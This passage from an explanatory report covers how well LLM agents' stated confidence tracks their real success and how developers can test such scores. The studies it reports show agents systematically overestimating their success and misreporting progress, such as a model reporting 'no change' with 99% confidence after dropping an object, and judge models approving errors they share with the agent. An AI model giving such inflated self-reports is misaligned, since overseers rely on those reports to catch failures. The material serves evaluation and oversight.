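Zhang and colleagues also tested three simpler ways to get one score for a run: the confidence at the last step, the lowest at any step, and the average. On ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, a standard agent's calibration errors were 0.306, 0.255 and 0.286, respectively. On WebShop, a simulated store, they were 0.335, 0.329 and 0.342. Using the lowest confidence gave the smallest error on both, but errors above 0.25 are still not close to good calibration. Adding each earlier confidence score and a short explanation of the agent's doubts to its history helped more,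 reducing the last-step error to 0.109 on ALFWorld and 0.185 on WebShop.

Overconfidence at single steps also compounds. If an agent reports 95% confidence at every step but succeeds only 90% of the time, its chance of completing twenty independent steps is 12%, rather than the 36% implied by its scores. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated questions and found a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains when they multiplied the scores. In the one setting where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

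### When agents can retry

This arithmetic assumes that an agent can never repair a failed step. If it could retry each failed step once, with an independent 95% chance of success, the success rate per step would rise to 99.75%, and the chance of completing twenty steps would be 95% instead of 36%. But the agent would have to notice every failure, and agents rarely notice partial or malformed data. A retry can also fail for the same reason as the first attempt.

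Lin and colleagues measured how often agents recovered from errors on ALFWorld, where runs could last up to 50 steps. A program that could solve each task calculated how many steps were still needed, and an action that increased this number counted as an error. The agents used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through a run, and Llama about a fifth of the way. Their stated confidence in that wrong action averaged 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama.

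In roughly 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Difficult tasks may also explain part of it, since they would produce both more errors and more failures.

The same runs show that errors cluster. Multiplying Qwen's success rates for each step predicted a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but the actual figure was 62%. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

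### Calibration at each point in a run

A developer can avoid combining step scores by asking the agent, at every step, for the chance that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for such forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A checkpoint is a point in the run where the agent gives a forecast. When the run ends, software labels all its checkpoints 1 for success or 0 for failure, then sorts the checkpoints from all runs into groups with similar forecasts:

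TC-ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |success rateₘ − average forecastₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of checkpoints in group *m*, and *n* is the total. This is the ordinary ECE, except that one run contributes several forecasts with the same outcome.

Of the four models tested, two answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one article, with at most six steps per question. The other two worked on ALFWorld. For comparison, a simple formula predicted success from the step number alone. In the table, a gap is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

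| Task and model | Successful runs | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC of forecast | AUROC of step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 | Significantly above 0.495 | 0.495 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

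Much as in Hathidara's tests, the agents' forecasts did not reliably beat the step number. They ranked runs better than the step number did for Gemini but much worse on ALFWorld, and the small difference for Qwen2.5-32B could be due to chance. Llama's AUROC was well below 0.5, so its higher forecasts tended to go with failure. The step number had lower calibration error for all four models, though the difference for Qwen2.5-32B could again be due to chance.

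The step number predicts success well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early. With Qwen3.5-9B, the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 will therefore probably fail, but the agents did not lower their forecasts enough.

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, and a single figure for all checkpoints can hide this. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The overall TC-ECE of 0.125 averages over these opposite errors, and it mostly reflects early steps because two-thirds of the runs ended after three steps. When Lin and colleagues fitted one correction to all the checkpoints, TC-ECE fell to 0.028, but the late overconfidence hardly changed. A developer who wants to stop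 failing runs should check the error at each step and the number of runs that reached it. Gemini's late overconfidence, for example, was measured on only 13 checkpoints.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents judge programming work that takes many steps. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems that require changes to about four files on average. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run code.

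Before the first agent started, the second agent based its estimate on only the task and the project. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code), with either a standard prompt or one that told it to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimate, with its AUROC in brackets.

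| Model | Actual success | Before | After, standard review | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, both before and after the work. Across models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks gave a chance below 30%.

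In all three cases, the agents' estimates separated good work from bad slightly better before the work than after a standard review of the finished patch, as measured by AUROC. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. On one task, an agent first put its chance of success at 45% because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. After reading a tidy patch that did not work, it raised its estimate to 82%.

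The pattern is only suggestive, however, because the samples are small and the intervals wide. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). These results are not enough to establish which time is better, or even that the reviews beat guessing, though the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

The estimates fell during the work. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so a rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

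The bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates and gave the best calibration of the methods Kaddour and colleagues compared. In one example, a standard reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that added a missing field to a search, but the patch failed. The bug-finding reviewer had given it 25% after following the data further and seeing that a later function would drop the field again.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount for good and bad patches (11 and 12 points). Rescaling the standard estimates would have corrected the percentages better and avoided a review that cost about twice as much. Confidence fell more for bad patches than for good ones with Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), but these differences could be due to chance.

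### Results with newer models

Newer models are still overconfident, though some by smaller margins. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open models to forecast their success at command-line tasks from the task description alone, and gave each model 32 attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters were overconfident by 22 to 41 points.

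GLM-5.2's better result comes partly from its higher success rate. It solved 73% of the easier set, so its average forecast could have been at most 27 points too high, while Gemini 3 Pro's could have been up to 78 points too high on SWE-bench Pro. Forecasts for single tasks show the problem with small models more directly. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

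*EmbodiedMonitor*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models controlled a figure in a simulated home and attempted 100 tasks, from simple gestures to errands with several parts. In about half of the runs, the software made something go wrong without an error message, such as a held object falling to the floor. The models had to predict which parts of the task they would complete and give their confidence that the prediction was exactly right.

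Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete almost everything. They lowered these predictions as they worked, but still overestimated what they had achieved once they finished. Calibration errors at that point ranged from 0.09 to 0.35. Their confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones much better than in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.87 before the work and 0.69 to 0.86 after it. Newer models may be better at assessing their own work, but the wide mix of easy and hard tasks also makes a good AUROC easier to achieve.

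In the experiment, a mistake about one step also affected the forecast for the whole task. When a model wrongly reported progress and kept its forecast, its confidence in that forecast tended to rise. When it changed the forecast after such a report, it expected to complete 31 percentage points more of the task on average, but its forecasts became 27 points less accurate. Models also overlooked lost progress. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash picked up a mop and reported progress, then dropped the mop and reported "no change", both times with 99% confidence.

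### Why the last step can be more informative

Confidence at the end of a run can be a good signal when the agent has been able to check its answer. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on three question sets, two of which required long web searches. At the last step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, stated confidence and all the measures based on token probabilities averaged 0.60 or less, and they were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

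Confidence seems to break down over many steps mainly because agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with answers that are hard to find online, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. A confidence score given halfway through a run often refers to a line of search that the agent later abandons. One agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% while it tried different searches, then rose to 95% after it found the right person and checked the details.

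On command-line tasks, the halfway AUROC was higher, between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Agents changed direction less often there, probably because commands alter files and an agent cannot simply abandon what it has done. A rule for stopping runs early might therefore work for a coding agent but not for a research agent.

The last-step result seems to conflict with the near-random reviews of finished patches, but the tasks, models and means of checking all differed. A research agent can compare a candidate answer with every clue in the question, and the command-line agents, whose final AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87, could run their code. The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could only read the patches.

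Even at the last step, the agent's confidence was too high. It averaged 65%, about twice the success rate, and the calibration error was 0.34. The scores still ranked answers well enough to be useful. When the final confidence was low, Li and colleagues had the agent start again, with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped during a run.

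### How tools change confidence

Whether a tool makes an agent more or less confident in its wrong answers may depend on the feedback the tool gives. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare tools that supply evidence, such as web search, with tools that verify, such as a program that runs code. They tested Qwen2.5-3B with no tool, with a tool it had only been told how to use, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

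| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 mathematics | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something, and the text often shares words with the question, so the model can mistake it for evidence that its answer is right. Faulty code may stop with an error message, which gives the model a reason to doubt its work.

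The experiment does not isolate the effect of the tool. The search questions were about general facts and the code questions were about mathematics, so the subject may account for some of the difference. Without training, access to the code tool reduced accuracy on all three mathematics sets, from 63.4% to 48.6% on MATH-500, so the lower confidence may partly reflect trouble writing code. The experiment also covered only one small model.

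The trained model also remained very overconfident when it used verification tools. Its average confidence in its wrong answers to mathematics questions was at least 0.868. A program checks only what the agent gives it, so a calculation based on the false $71.2 billion figure runs without an error message.

### When several agents agree

Agreement between agents is strong evidence only if they make their errors independently. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and both answers are equally common. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. If they always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent's answer.

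Kaddour and colleagues found an extreme case of false consensus. They counted a forecast made before the work as predicting success if it was above 50%, and failure otherwise. The three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. The models came from three different companies, but all three strongly tended to expect success at tasks they mostly failed. Predicting failure every time would have been right for 65% to 78% of attempts, depending on the model.

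Each model forecast the result of its own attempt, so the 13% is not the accuracy of a vote on one shared answer, and it depends partly on how the study counted tasks that some models solved and others did not.

With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right. Kaddour and colleagues call this productive disagreement. The prompt may not be the only reason for the improvement, because these reviewers had seen finished patches, while the earlier forecasts were made before any work began. An accuracy of 38% is also too low to justify accepting a patch because three reviewers approved it.

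Agents that exchange messages can be even less independent. Lin and colleagues point out that when an agent accepts another's confident claim, it also takes on the uncertainty behind it, often without information about where the claim came from. Two high confidence scores in a database may therefore both depend on the same misread figure.

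## How to test whether confidence tracks correctness

A developer tests a confidence score by taking a sample of records and comparing each record's score with whether the record is correct. The arithmetic takes minutes, but choosing the records and finding out which are correct takes much longer, and most misleading results come from those two steps.

Suppose a company extracts the cost of goods sold from annual filings and stores each figure with a confidence score. It wants to know whether it can accept figures scored above 0.9 without a review, so it checks 200 records and gets this result:

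| Score | Records | Correct | Share correct | Score minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 96 | 80% | 15 points |
| 0.75 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 5 points |
| All (average 0.84) | 200 | 146 | 73% | 11 points |

### Preparing the test

The company first writes down the claim that the score applies to, such as "the stored figure equals the cost of goods sold in the filing for the stated year, to the nearest $0.1 billion". A figure copied perfectly from the wrong year then counts as an error.

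A company testing its system also records how the system produces the confidence score, including the prompt and the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked seven models to state their confidence on scales of different lengths. For every model, confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A test result therefore applies only to the prompt and scale that the company used.

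Next, the company draws records at random from those that its system has processed in ordinary use. Labels it already has from records that reviewers checked because the scores were low can't replace this random sample. In the example, reviewers would have checked the 80 records scored below 0.9, of which 50 are correct. The company would estimate an accuracy of 62.5%, and it would see none of the 24 errors among the 120 records it plans to accept. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what such partial labels can establish. Here, the 120 unchecked records could all be wrong or all be right, so the overall accuracy could be anywhere between 25% and 85%.

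Not every record needs the same chance of selection. To learn more about the rarer scores, the company could check equal numbers of records at each score and then weight each group by its share of all records:

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.73

Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.67. The method works even if the score is badly calibrated, because the score only sorts records into groups. But labeling the same number of records from each group is an inefficient way to measure overall accuracy. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, with 200 labels per audit. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when the labels were split equally among the groups and 2.46 points when they were split in proportion to group size.

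A person then compares each figure with the original filing, because the agent's notes, or text that another program extracted from the filing, could contain the same error. The person should not see the score, because a 0.95 next to a figure may lead them to check it less carefully. The company also needs a rule for harmless differences in format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", which caused errors by the grading software in Sánchez's test. Records without a score get their own row in the table, because leaving them out could hide many errors.

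Before looking at any results, the company splits the labelled records into two parts. It can use one part to choose a prompt or a threshold, but keeps the other for the final test. If it tried ten prompts and kept the one with the lowest calibration error, that error would be low partly by luck, which would not recur on new records. All the figures from one filing should go into the same part, since a blurred scan can spoil several of them at once. The 200 records in the table are the held-out part.

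### Computing the metrics

A reliability diagram plots the average confidence of each group on the horizontal axis and the share of correct records on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated, and points below it show overconfidence. The three points in the example are (0.95, 0.80), (0.75, 0.70) and (0.55, 0.50), all below the diagonal. Real agents can be much more overconfident than this. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) includes 15 such diagrams for GPT-5.1, one for each combination of three prompts and five sets of tasks. The curve is below the diagonal in all 15.

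The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n* is the number of records, and *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*. In the example:

0.60 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.11

The Brier score doesn't need groups. It averages the squared difference between each confidence *c* and the outcome *Y*, which is 1 for a correct record and 0 for a wrong one:

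Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)²

A correct record scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 200 records add up to 40.1, so the Brier score is 0.2005. If the system had given every record a score of 0.73, its Brier score would have been 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197. That is slightly better, although a constant score cannot tell any record from another. A decomposition from 1973, which Lin and colleagues describe, shows how this happens:

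0.1971 − 0.0111 + 0.0145 = 0.2005

The first number is the Brier score of the constant. The second is the improvement from sorting the records into groups with different accuracies, and the third is the penalty for stating the wrong percentages. The company's scores contain information about which records are correct, but the wrong percentages raise the Brier score by more than that information lowers it. With the same groups and accurate percentages, the Brier score would be 0.186.

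AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a random correct record has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*c* of correct > *c* of wrong) + ½ P(*c* of correct = *c* of wrong)

The 146 correct and 54 wrong records form 7,884 pairs. The correct record has the higher score in 3,405 pairs, and the two scores are equal in 3,054. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (3,405 + 1,527) / 7,884, or about 0.63. More than a third of the pairs are ties, which limits how high AUROC can be.

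The risk–coverage curve answers the company's question most directly. For a threshold *t*, coverage is the share of records that the company would accept, and risk is the share of accepted records that are wrong:

coverage(*t*) = (records with *c* ≥ *t*) / *n*

risk(*t*) = (wrong records with *c* ≥ *t*) / (records with *c* ≥ *t*)

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 20.0% |
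| 0.75 | 85% | 22.9% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 27.0% |

If the company accepts every figure scored above 0.9, it will let 24 errors into its database for every 120 records it accepts, whereas a score of 0.95 implies six. Sending 40% of the records to reviewers lowers the error rate among the rest only from 27% to 20%. Some studies report the area under this curve, but a company that has chosen a threshold needs only the point for that threshold. Lin and colleagues add that for agents the curve leaves out the consequences of stopping partway through a task, when the work is half done or the agent has already changed something it cannot undo.

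### Splitting by task type and difficulty

An average can hide a score that works for some records and fails for others. Suppose 80 of the 120 records scored 0.95 come from digital filings and 40 from scanned ones:

| Source | Records scored 0.95 | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital filings | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Scanned filings | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The score is exactly right for digital filings but only slightly better than chance for scans. The overall figure of 80% describes neither group, and it would change if the company received more scans.

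Choi and colleagues found such a difference. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of the models they compared, both on text questions and on questions that included images. But on the questions with images, its average confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy and its ECE was 0.108. A buyer who had read only the text result would have expected better-calibrated scores on scanned pages than the model could give.

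The company should split the records by something the system can observe before anyone knows the right answer, such as file type or page count, so that it can use the split in operation. It should also choose the splits in advance. If it divides the records into 20 parts and calculates a 95% interval for each, about one interval will miss the true value by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026), which compares models, addresses this problem by correcting for every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

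### Sampling error

The 96 correct records out of 120 come from one sample, and another would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval shows how far the true share could plausibly be from the observed share *p*:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.80 and *n* = 120, the interval runs from about 72% to 86%. Since 95% lies far outside it, chance does not plausibly explain the overconfidence. But the interval is 56% to 81% for the records scored 0.75 and 33% to 67% for those scored 0.55, so both scores could be well calibrated.

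Many evaluations use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that its intervals are too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When every record is correct, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval for 20 correct records out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

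A sample of this size is large enough to reveal a bad score but too small to confirm a very good one. If 114 of the 120 records had been correct, matching the 95% that the score implies, the interval would have been about 90% to 98%. The error rate could then be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, and a system that is acceptable at 2% may be unacceptable at 10%. To measure an error rate of 5% to within two percentage points, the company would need to check about 460 records with that score.

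The other metrics are uncertain too. The 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.63 is about 0.54 to 0.71. The difference between the Brier scores of 0.2005 and 0.197 could easily be due to chance, so the sample doesn't establish that the constant would do better.

### How grouping and sample size affect ECE

The value of ECE also depends on how the tester groups the scores. In the example all three groups are overconfident, so merging them would still give 0.11. But suppose 24 of the 30 records scored 0.55 had been correct instead of 15. That group would then be underconfident, and merging it with others would hide part of the error:

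| Grouping | ECE |
|---|---|
| One group for each score | 0.140 |
| 0.55 and 0.75 together, 0.95 separately | 0.115 |
| All records together | 0.065 |

Studies usually divide the confidence scale into ten equal parts, which suits scores that are spread out, but most stated confidence clusters on a few values. In Dai and Wang's main test of six models, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's answers, so most of the ten parts were empty or nearly empty. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. With so few values, giving each common one its own row is simpler, as in the company's table.

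For scores that vary continuously, a procedure called ECESweep chooses the number of groups from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes how ECESweep increases the number of groups as long as accuracy keeps rising from each group to the next.

Small samples make ECE too high on average. Even a perfectly calibrated system will, by chance, have a few too many correct records in one group and a few too few in another. ECE takes the absolute size of each gap, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. With the company's mix of scores, a perfectly calibrated system would have an average ECE of about 0.03 in samples of 200 records and about 0.11 in samples of 20, the same as the company's result. A small sample can therefore make well-calibrated scores look poorly calibrated, and comparing ECE between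 a large group and a small one will usually make the large one look better calibrated.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a closely related measure, that this bias becomes negligible in large samples only if the number of groups grows more slowly than the number of records. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids this upward bias by estimating the gaps on one set of records and measuring the error on another. Its error estimate can be too low if the first set yields poor estimates of the gaps.

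A tester can also simulate a perfectly calibrated system with the same group sizes to see how large an ECE tends to arise by chance. Lin and colleagues did this for agents' forecasts at different steps of a run. For each of five methods, they compared the ECE at the worst step with the ECE for all steps together. The worst step's ECE was up to nine times as high, but the simulation showed that chance could explain the difference for four of the methods.

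### Steps of one run are not independent samples

The intervals above assume that each record is a separate piece of evidence. If several figures come from the same filing, they tend to be right or wrong together, and the sample contains less information than its size suggests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, measures this with a formula from survey statistics, the design effect:

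design effect = 1 + ρ(*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the average number of records per filing, and ρ is the correlation between records from the same filing. Suppose the 120 records scored 0.95 come from 20 filings, six from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5, so the 120 records carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The interval widens from 72–86% to about 67–89%.

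The problem is worst when an agent forecasts at every step whether its whole task will succeed. All steps in a run share one outcome, so ρ is 1. If a tester collects 200 forecasts from 20 runs of ten steps each, the design effect is 10 and the sample contains only 20 independent outcomes.

This can matter a great deal in ordinary benchmarks too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error, which determines the width of the interval, was 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage and 0.44 when it treated every question as independent. Miller advises testers to report the number of such clusters as well as the number of questions.

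*evalci* calculates intervals for clustered data by resampling the data thousands of times, drawing whole clusters rather than single observations. For agents, a cluster would be a run. With few clusters, the common methods still give intervals that are too narrow, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters. A developer with the budget to label only 100 figures would therefore learn more from labelling one figure in each of 100 filings than ten figures in each of ten filings.

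### When the score only reflects length

A score can pass a test without containing any information about the quality of the work. Matsnev had GPT-5.1 agents state a confidence at every step, then multiplied these to get one score per run. On ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, the scores separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Matsnev then replaced every stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across three prompts, each tested on 100 tasks.

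| Tasks | Product of stated confidence | Product of random numbers | 1 ÷ number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.900 to 0.962 | 0.916 to 0.944 | 0.957 to 0.991 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.781 to 0.879 | 0.712 to 0.814 | 0.735 to 0.835 |
| REAL (copies of 11 websites) | 0.455 to 0.657 | 0.395 to 0.540 | 0.375 to 0.529 |

The random numbers worked on ALFWorld because their product shrinks with every step, and failed runs were longer. The product of ten such numbers averages about one in a thousand, and the product of thirty about one in a billion. Failed runs therefore got lower scores whatever confidence the agent had stated. On WebShop, the stated confidence did better than random numbers with all three prompts, so it may have added some information there.

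Matsnev's written formula also takes a root of the product, which would remove most of the effect of length. But the published calibration errors are consistent with scores close to zero, so they must have been calculated from the product without the root. Averaging the confidence scores or taking the root would reduce this problem.

The remedy is to calculate the same metric for length alone and see whether the confidence score does better, much as Hathidara did with step number and output length. The comparison has to use only information available while the run is in progress. In a test by Lin and colleagues on questions that needed several searches, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Using the final length raised the AUROC of a simple predictor from 0.562 to 0.645, but the final length isn't available until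 the run ends.

### When the labels are wrong

Length can also distort a test through the correctness labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence scores using seven automatic methods of judging correctness, and the ranking of the scores changed with the method. Some methods counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, which penalized long answers even when they were right. The probability of a whole answer, used as a confidence score, is also lower for long answers. It therefore agreed with those labels for a reason unrelated to correctness, and answer length by itself looked like a competitive confidence score.

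Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling errors unrelated to a confidence score move AUROC towards 0.5 but do not favor any score over another. They also prove that errors that share a cause with the score can make it look better or worse than it is.

In one study, judge models agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, and answer length ranked last among the confidence scores when judges did the labelling. The study recommends using a judge after checking it against human labels. But those judges could see the reference answer, which a company's judge usually doesn't have.

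Choi and colleagues tested judges in that harder position. If *a* is the true accuracy, *s* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *f* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the judge will report an accuracy of:

*q* = *s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

On the questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. A judge with these rates would report an accuracy of 72% for the company's 200 records, close to the true 73%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. But it would report 76% for the records scored 0.95 and 62% for those scored 0.55, when the true figures are 80% and 50%. AUROC would fall from 0.63 to 0.55. So agreement on overall accuracy doesn't show that a judge is good enough to test a confidence score.

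The company can correct for the judge's errors by solving the equation for *a*:

*a* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction needs human labels to estimate *s* and *f*, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. This often takes more human work than it saves. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairs of models on text questions and found only six in which correcting a judge would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly. They found none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its judgements would take four times as many labels as direct checking for the same precision. The 84% overstates the judge's skill, because even a judge that accepts every answer is right whenever the answer is correct. In the company's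 example, such a judge would be right 73% of the time.

### When the judge makes the same errors

The correction assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept a wrong answer whatever the answer's confidence score. If the judge often misreads the same pages as the agent, it will accept the agent's most confident errors more often than its other ones. Suppose 96 of the 120 records scored 0.95 are correct, and the judge accepts all of them plus 18 of the 24 wrong ones. The company would count 114 correct records out of 120, or 95%, and conclude that the score was perfectly calibrated.

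Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them, so a stronger model used as a judge may still share the errors it is supposed to catch.

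Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, treating their answers as correct. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves. Santilli and colleagues warn of a related risk when one model both grades the answers and produces the confidence score. People should therefore label at least a random sample of the records that the judge accepted at high confidence, since a confidence threshold would let any errors in those records through.

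### Easy samples and later changes

A sample that is easier than real use can also make confidence scores look more reliable than they are. If the company had tested only digital filings, 76 of the 80 records scored 0.95 would have been correct. The calibration error for that score would have been zero, and the company would have missed the problem with scans. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that on tasks with high accuracy, a system that is always highly confident gets a deceptively low ECE. Public benchmarks and a supplier's demonstration documents carry this risk because they may leave out the blurred, unusual or incomplete documents that cause errors.

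Test results also go out of date, because a change to the model version, the prompt, the tools or the mix of documents can affect how well a score is calibrated. The company should repeat the test on a fresh random sample after each such change. It should also repeat the test at regular intervals in between, because a supplier may update a model without changing its name.

If a judge does the labelling, the company also has to retest the judge. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that estimating a judge's error rates once and applying them to two models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent certainty. A company could easily make this mistake when comparing its old model with a new one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) says that more research is needed on cases where the style of answers changes between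 the labelled sample and later use.

### What a calibration claim should report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and they want reviewers to treat a missing one as a gap in the method. A single number would still leave a buyer unable to judge most of the problems above. A credible claim reports:

- the event that the score refers to, and how the system produces the score, including the prompt and scale
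- the model version and the date of the test
- where the records came from, how the tester selected them, and how many separate documents or runs they represent
- who or what labelled the records, against which source, and how often a judge disagreed with people
- whether the tester kept these records separate from those used to choose the prompt, threshold or correction
- the number of records and the share correct at each level of confidence, including records without a score
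- ECE with the grouping rule, the Brier score, AUROC and the error rate above the intended threshold, all with intervals
- the same results for each main type of task, next to those of a constant score and of length alone

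## Recalibration, thresholds and review

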